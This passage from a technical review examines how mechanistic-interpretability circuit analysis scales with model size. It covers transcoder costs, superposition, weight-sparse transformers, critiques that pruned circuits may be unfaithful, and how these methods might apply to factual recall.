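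Finding circuits still requires human judgement, even with better tools. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies attribution graphs to Gemma-3-4b-it, a four-billion-parameter Google model that takes text and images. Its method trains a separate transcoder for each layer, calculates the graph and deletes weak edges automatically. Human experts then work out the final circuit.

Component-level work on open models has also focused on fairly small ones. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, another 2026 paper, compares circuits in five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with two to four billion parameters. Even the largest has less than a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters.

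### Costs that grow with size

Searching a larger graph takes proportionally more computation. By the formula for Pythia, a model with Chinchilla's layers and heads has about 13.4 million edges, compared with 1,324 in Pythia-70m, so ACDC would need about 10,000 times as many tests. Each test would take roughly 1,000 times as much computation because the model has 1,000 times as many parameters, so the whole search would take about ten million times as much.

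Other methods avoid much of this increase. Gradient methods need only a few runs of the model, and Lieberum and colleagues calculated all the direct effects for a prompt from a single run.

Using features also requires training the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and 3,844 hours for the nine-billion-parameter version. Training time rises 18-fold for a model 4.5 times as large. Part of the rise reflects the researchers' choices, since the larger dictionary has 2.5 times as many features and is trained on three times as much text. The remaining factor of about 2.4 comes from the larger model's extra layers and wider vectors.

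The resulting graphs can also be very large. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) traced the features of Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells rather than language. The features in one layer had 1,393,850 edges to three later layers. The paper estimates that the whole graph, with 18 layers and about 4,000 active features in each, would have tens of millions of edges.

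### Long tails of small effects

In Chinchilla, the 45 selected components each supplied an average of 1.8% of the positive direct effect. The last 20% came from many much smaller contributions among the other 5,155 components. Adding nodes to an attribution graph also brings diminishing returns. In the acronym example, going from 27 to 55 nodes raised completeness by about 0.004 per added node, while going from 137 to 236 raised it by only about 0.0004. A short account can therefore cover most of a behaviour, but improving it further requires many more parts.

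Some evidence from copying tasks suggests that the tail matters more in larger models. The small losses from ACDC's deletions added up to a larger divergence in the bigger Pythia models, but Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the circuits in Pythia-1.4b retained 83 to 94% of the full model's accuracy. The tail may therefore matter much more for explaining the model's probabilities than for getting the right answer.

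### Superposition

Superposition makes single neurons hard to read, and switching to features does not remove it, because the features still overlap. For random directions in vectors with d entries, the typical overlap is about 1/√d, as in Smith and colleagues' account of recall. With n features, the largest overlap of one feature with any other would be about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}$$

With 4,096 entries and 30 million features, these values are 0.016 and 0.09. Real features are not random, but the example shows why a search for the strongest connections can find accidental ones. Ameisen and colleagues saw this in the 18-layer model, where many of the strongest connections to a feature for naming games came from apparently unrelated features. Such a connection has no effect if the two features are never active on the same text. Weighting connections by how often the two features were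 active together made more of them interpretable, but it also hides features that keep another feature inactive.

It is not clear that superposition gets worse with size. A larger model may store more features (n), but its vectors are also wider (d), and in the formula the largest accidental overlap falls as d increases unless n grows exponentially with d. Superposition also cannot explain all the difficulty, because Lieberum and colleagues found that the correct letter heads had a messy meaning even on prompts where they expected little superposition.

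### Imperfect dictionaries

Reconstruction errors were larger in the production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, than in the small 18-layer research model, despite a larger dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues' best transcoder for the 18-layer model had ten million features, used an average of 88 per token, and had a normalised error of 11.5%. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, used an average of 235 per token, and had an error of 21.7%. This fits the idea that larger models need much larger dictionaries, but the comparison doesn't isolate size because the researchers set the penalty on active features differently for the two models and trained the transcoders on different kinds of text.

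A larger dictionary also doesn't always give a clearer explanation. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. Each feature they found covered only some of the contexts, and the features became more specific as the dictionary grew. This kind of splitting could have inflated Uddin and colleagues' node counts.

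The type of transcoder also affects the graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven features, all representing Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer. This made the graph easier to read but hid how features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthened each other in the per-layer graph. Because the training penalty applies to every active feature, a cross-layer transcoder may learn a direct route where the original model takes several steps. The direct connection from Dallas to Austin could partly be such an artefact.

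To check for this kind of difference, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects had similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. These limits of the method would remain to some extent even if every model stayed the same size.

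### Missing baselines and restricted access

Researchers can't compare a behaviour across model sizes if small models lack it. Lieberum and colleagues tested three Chinchilla models on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, and scored either the letter or the full text of each answer.

| Chinchilla size | Accuracy, letters | Accuracy, answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
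| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model had some of the knowledge but could not match it to an answer letter. It also failed a simpler test, which only required picking the option that contained a given word fragment. There was therefore no circuit from the smaller model to compare with the 45 components in the 70B model.

Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently difficult, so size probably wasn't the fundamental obstacle. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* studies multiple-choice tasks in models with two to four billion parameters, so researchers may now be able to make the comparison that wasn't possible with Chinchilla.

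Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Chinchilla or Claude 3.5 Haiku, or try other methods on them, because Google DeepMind and Anthropic have not released the weights. Even inside Google DeepMind, Lieberum and colleagues had to redesign their software extensively to study a large model. Using open models would solve the access problem but would not reduce the computing required, and because those models have different training data and designs, results from them may not apply to closed models.

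### Whether more training would clean up circuits

One explanation for these messy circuits is that training does not require a model to use a single clean method. When the second answer is right, a model can use its position in the list, its label B, or the presence of one wrong answer before it. Using all three cues can improve the prediction, and if the training text almost always labels the second option B, the model can predict well without separating "second" from "B". Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel mechanisms on almost every prompt they studied, and call the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers their most consistent finding.

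The opposing view is that these models have not finished learning. Chinchilla's developers chose its size and training length to get the best performance from a fixed amount of computation, so they stopped while further training would still have improved it. It was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 107 for Pythia-2.8B. A small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition in 2023 provides evidence that longer training can clean up a circuit. It first memorised its training examples, then developed a general method, and finally lost most of the memorised solution.

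This process has less scope in factual recall, because a general rule can replace a memorised table of sums but not a memorised list of athletes' sports. The number of active heads in OLMo-7B also rose during training, whereas cleaning up would suggest a fall, although that count was not checked by ablation.

More capable models may still have more interpretable parts. Ameisen and colleagues describe the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku as often more abstract than those of the 18-layer model, and they chose Haiku to study addition because its patterns were clearer. Lindsey and colleagues also found more features that work across languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. Size, training and dictionaries all differed in these comparisons, so the comparisons can't show which of these factors was responsible.

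For now, the steps that look up facts seem more likely to stay messy than those that follow a general rule, such as matching an answer to its letter. Researchers could test the claim about rules by repeating the random-letter experiment on snapshots of one model during training. If training cleans up the correct letter heads, the explanation based on list position should work better on random letters as training continues. If the training text never separates position from label, ordinary training may not clean up these heads, and researchers would have to change the data or the training objective, as some have done by penalising dense connections.

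## Models trained to have small circuits

The comparisons so far used models as their developers had trained them, so the effect of size was hard to separate from the effects of data, design and amount of training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained small transformers in which most of the weights are zero. They could widen these models without adding nonzero weights, which makes it possible to test whether a model's size determines the size of its circuits.

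### Forcing weights to zero

In an ordinary, "dense" model, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to nearly every entry (or channel) of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues started from a design close to GPT-2 and a dataset of 35 billion tokens of Python code. After each training step, they kept only the K largest weights in each matrix:

$$W_{ij} \leftarrow \begin{cases} W_{ij} & \text{if } |W_{ij}| \text{ is among the } K \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

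Training begins with a dense model, and K usually falls to its target over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

The nodes in these circuits are much smaller than the heads and MLP blocks of earlier sections. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel (one entry of a query, key or value vector), or a place where a block reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. The simplest MLP circuit, one neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges. The sizes of these circuits therefore can't be compared with the edge counts for Pythia or GPT-2.

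To find a circuit, the researchers learned masks as in Edge Pruning, but for nodes instead of edges, and held each removed node at its average value over the training data. They adjusted the number of nodes until the error on the task was exactly 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right token (e^−0.15). Using the same target for every model avoids the problem of unequal faithfulness in the Pythia comparison. They also retuned the search for every combination of model and task, with 256 pruning runs each.

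In each of the 20 tasks, the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one task, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. None of the tasks is factual recall. The closest is probably guessing from a file's name whether the program will read the file or write to it, which depends on associations learned in training. The overall measure of circuit size is the geometric mean of the edge counts across tasks, which keeps one very large circuit from dominating.

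### Smaller circuits in wider models

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with similar errors on ordinary code, and found that the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. Ablating only the sparse model's circuits severely damaged performance, so these circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Part of the gap comes from how edges are counted. The search removes nodes, and every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes counts as an edge. Ten neurons that read from the same ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model, but only 20 in a sparse model where each neuron reads from two of them. The ratio of 16 therefore doesn't mean the dense model uses 16 times as many nodes.

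Width had a separate effect. Reducing the number of nonzero weights at a fixed width made circuits smaller but the model less capable. Widening the model improved this trade-off. When the number of nonzero weights stayed the same, the wider model was both more capable and had smaller circuits. One reason is that a wider model has more possible arrangements of the same weights. Specifying which of N weights are nonzero takes roughly

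$$L_0 \log_2 N \text{ bits}$$

where L₀ is the number of nonzero weights. Making N ten times as large adds about 3.3 bits per nonzero weight. The weights are also spread over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer connections.

These results show that larger models don't necessarily have larger circuits. They also fit Chris Olah's suggestion that spare capacity allows a cleaner solution, at least when training discourages a model from using that capacity for many overlapping connections. But ordinary scaling increases both width and the number of nonzero weights, which had opposite effects on circuit size in this experiment. We therefore can't tell from these results whether circuits grow or shrink as a dense model gets larger.

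Longer training made the models more capable but generally made their circuits larger. This counts against the idea that messy circuits are just a sign of unfinished training, though the evidence covers only small models of code.

### How one circuit closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The opening token is a bracket followed by a double or single quotation mark. The first MLP block produces two signals from this token. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

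An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening token and copies the kind of mark it contained. A positive value promotes the double closing mark, and a negative value promotes the single one. The query is nearly constant because the model only has to find the opening mark, wherever it is.

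The four main parts of the circuit (two neurons, one key and query channel, and one value channel) have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this task uses 9 of them. Some nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data, while others also respond to different things. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple. Explaining each one took about a day of work, and they removed some unnecessary nodes by hand.

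A second circuit gave a better test of the explanation. To determine whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, so two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20. The researchers predicted that a long nested list would make the model close only one bracket, and it did, even with nothing ablated. Long nested lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. These results are strong evidence that the circuit reflects how the original model solves the task, and some evidence that dense models use a similar method.

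### Training cost and bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, mainly because GPUs do most of their arithmetic in units designed for solid blocks of numbers. These units are inefficient when the nonzero weights are scattered. On an H100, they can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

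Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed scaling as a main weakness of the method in 2026. Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, but do not expect the method to produce a competitive frontier model. In the online post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the project writes that having to train new models is a drawback, but that the team accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

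To study existing models, the team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and connected them with "bridges". These are maps that translate the internal values of one model into those of the other before each attention and MLP block. Training also requires that a run can begin in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other with nearly the same predictions as the dense model. A change to one channel i of the sparse model then becomes a change to the dense model's vector h:

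$$\Delta h = s\,(a'_i - a_i)\,d_i$$

where aᵢ is the channel's current value, a′ᵢ its value on a contrasting prompt, dᵢ the bridge's direction for that channel, and s a strength between 0 and 1.

This worked for two tasks, using two four-layer sparse models that were each bridged to the same four-layer dense model. Changing the channel for double quotation marks made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. Changing a channel for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect. The results show that the bridged models share some information in a form the bridge can translate, but they don't establish that the dense model uses the same circuit.

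### Small circuits that may be unfaithful

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main comparison on simple English stories instead of code. The two-layer models had to choose a pronoun to match a name, do a simplified version of IOI, or decide whether a sentence ended in a question mark. Drori counted nodes, which avoids the bias in counting edges. At equal error, the sparse models had smaller circuits on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

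Drori then found several signs that the circuits did not show what the full models were doing. The clearest came from a nonsense task, in which the pruned model had to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same sentence about Rita with "when". The original model had no reason to learn this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore partly create a behaviour by removing particular nodes.

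In the real pronoun task, one head attended strongly to the name in the complete model but equally to every word in the circuit. The circuit succeeded only because its remaining value channels responded almost exclusively to names. In other circuits, individual nodes responded to different things before and after pruning.

The circuits could also fail on prompts where the complete model succeeded. In Drori's IOI prompts, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the right pronoun matches the first name. The two names always had opposite genders during the search, so a circuit could also succeed by predicting the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times on one model, and 77 runs reached an error below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits used this second rule and failed when both names had the same gender. The complete model gave the right pronoun an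 average probability of 81% on those prompts, so it can't have relied on that rule.

One cause may be the rescaling step that also contributes to self-repair. Removing most nodes reduces the norm of the residual stream, so this step magnifies what is left, and a few weak nodes can produce a confident answer. Fixing the scale at its original value led to much larger circuits, which generalised better in one model but worse in another.

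It is unclear how far the criticism applies to Gao and colleagues' own circuits. They used mean ablation, whereas Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits. Drori acknowledges that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for the pronoun task. A commenter on Drori's post reports that mean ablation generally gave smaller circuits in their own experiments. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits were not fully faithful by a stricter standard, which replaces each node outside the circuit with values from many real inputs instead of one average. They argued that unnatural values should usually make a circuit look worse, not better, but the nonsense task is a counterexample, at least for zero ablation.

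Another reply suggests a harder test. Suppose the circuit gives the right answer a lead of 1, while two nodes outside it contribute +3 and −3. Removing both leaves the lead unchanged, although each has a large effect. The test would let an adversary choose which of the excluded nodes U to ablate, so as to make the error 𝓛 as large as possible:

$$\text{worst-case error} = \max_{A \subseteq U} \mathcal{L}(\text{model with } A \text{ ablated})$$

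Removing only the node that contributes +3 gives a lead of −2, so the circuit fails. The adversary has to make one choice for a whole batch of prompts, so it can't exploit random noise on each prompt.

Drori's results cast more doubt on the exact counts than on the training method, as Drori also says. Both the sparse and the dense models went through the same pruning procedure, so sparse models may still have smaller circuits under a better test. Nobody appears to have checked whether the difference would still be sixteenfold. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger because the circuit correctly predicted errors in the complete model.

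### Explaining single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and left the rest of the model intact, rather than pruning it. They recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then proposed up to 100 short rules for when the weight mattered, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

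To score a rule f, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and then everywhere except where it did not:

$$\text{score}(f) = \min\left(R_f,\; 1 - R_{\neg f}\right)$$

R is the share of the lost performance that restoring the weight recovers. If restoring it where the rule applies recovers 90% and restoring it elsewhere recovers 5%, the score is 0.9. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored reliably above 0.75 on new text and applied to at most half of all positions.

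| Model | Training text | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | General text | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the fairest because both were trained on the same stories. It supports the claim that sparse training makes a model's parts easier to interpret, independently of how small the pruned circuits are. Still, about 85 to 90% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule. The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it does, and most depend on only one word or its immediate neighbours.

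### Splitting the weights of existing models

A cheaper approach starts from a dense model that already exists. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices:

$$W \approx AB, \qquad \min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}_h \lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B$$

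Here h is an input the matrix receives on ordinary text. Column i of A and row i of B form one unit, which reads a few input channels and writes to a few output channels. Researchers can rank and ablate these units like other components.

Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small with sparse versions and then adjusted the nonzero values. The resulting model had an error of 3.44 when predicting text, about the same as the 3.45 of a sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion.

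Circuits in the two models were about equally good on greater-than and pronoun tasks. On IOI and a code-documentation completion task, removing the circuits harmed performance in the converted GPT-2 but did little harm in the model trained from scratch. This is a weak test of Gao and colleagues' method, because about a third of the comparison model's weights were nonzero, versus one in 1,000 in their sparsest models.

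The method also worked on Qwen3.5-27B, but Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix in that model. They tested several sizes of Qwen2.5 to compare methods, but did not examine whether circuits grow with model size. Sparse circuits may not always require special training or decomposition. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

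### What might carry over to factual recall

Some steps of factual recall resemble the tasks in these experiments. For example, an attention head that moves information from "France" to the end of the prompt does much the same job as the head in these experiments that copies the type of quotation mark. Sparse training could plausibly make this part of the circuit small and readable.

The lookup is harder to do with a small circuit because no single rule gives the sports of 1,500 athletes. A model can close every string with one rule, so that circuit stays the same size however many strings the model processes. Suppose a sparse model had one neuron per athlete, with one edge each from the first name and surname and one to the sport. The lookup would then use three edges for one athlete and 4,500 for all of them. A study of recall would have to report both numbers, because the circuit for each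 athlete could be clear even if the full circuit was very large.

A sparse model might not store facts this way, because sharing neurons between athletes saves capacity and a limit on nonzero weights makes capacity scarcer. Gao and colleagues gave their models a separate dense table of which token tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights would not have to memorise those frequencies. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, that table has about 4.2 million entries. Facts about multi-word names would not fit in a table of token pairs, so the sparse weights would have to store them along with everything else.

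None of the tasks in the circuit comparisons by Gao, Drori or Yan and their colleagues tests recall of facts about particular people or places. Drori's pronoun task comes closest because the model must have learned the usual gender of ten names, but each answer is one of only two words. Yan and colleagues used seven factual prompts, but only to check that editing an unrelated answer had few side effects.

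A direct test would train sparse and dense models on text containing invented facts, vary the number of facts and model width separately, and compare circuits at equal accuracy. It would also repeat the search with the answers shuffled between subjects, an essential control suggested by Drori's nonsense task. If pruning finds a circuit for the shuffled facts that is almost as small as the one for the learned facts, circuit size mostly reflects the mask's freedom to choose which parts of the model to keep.
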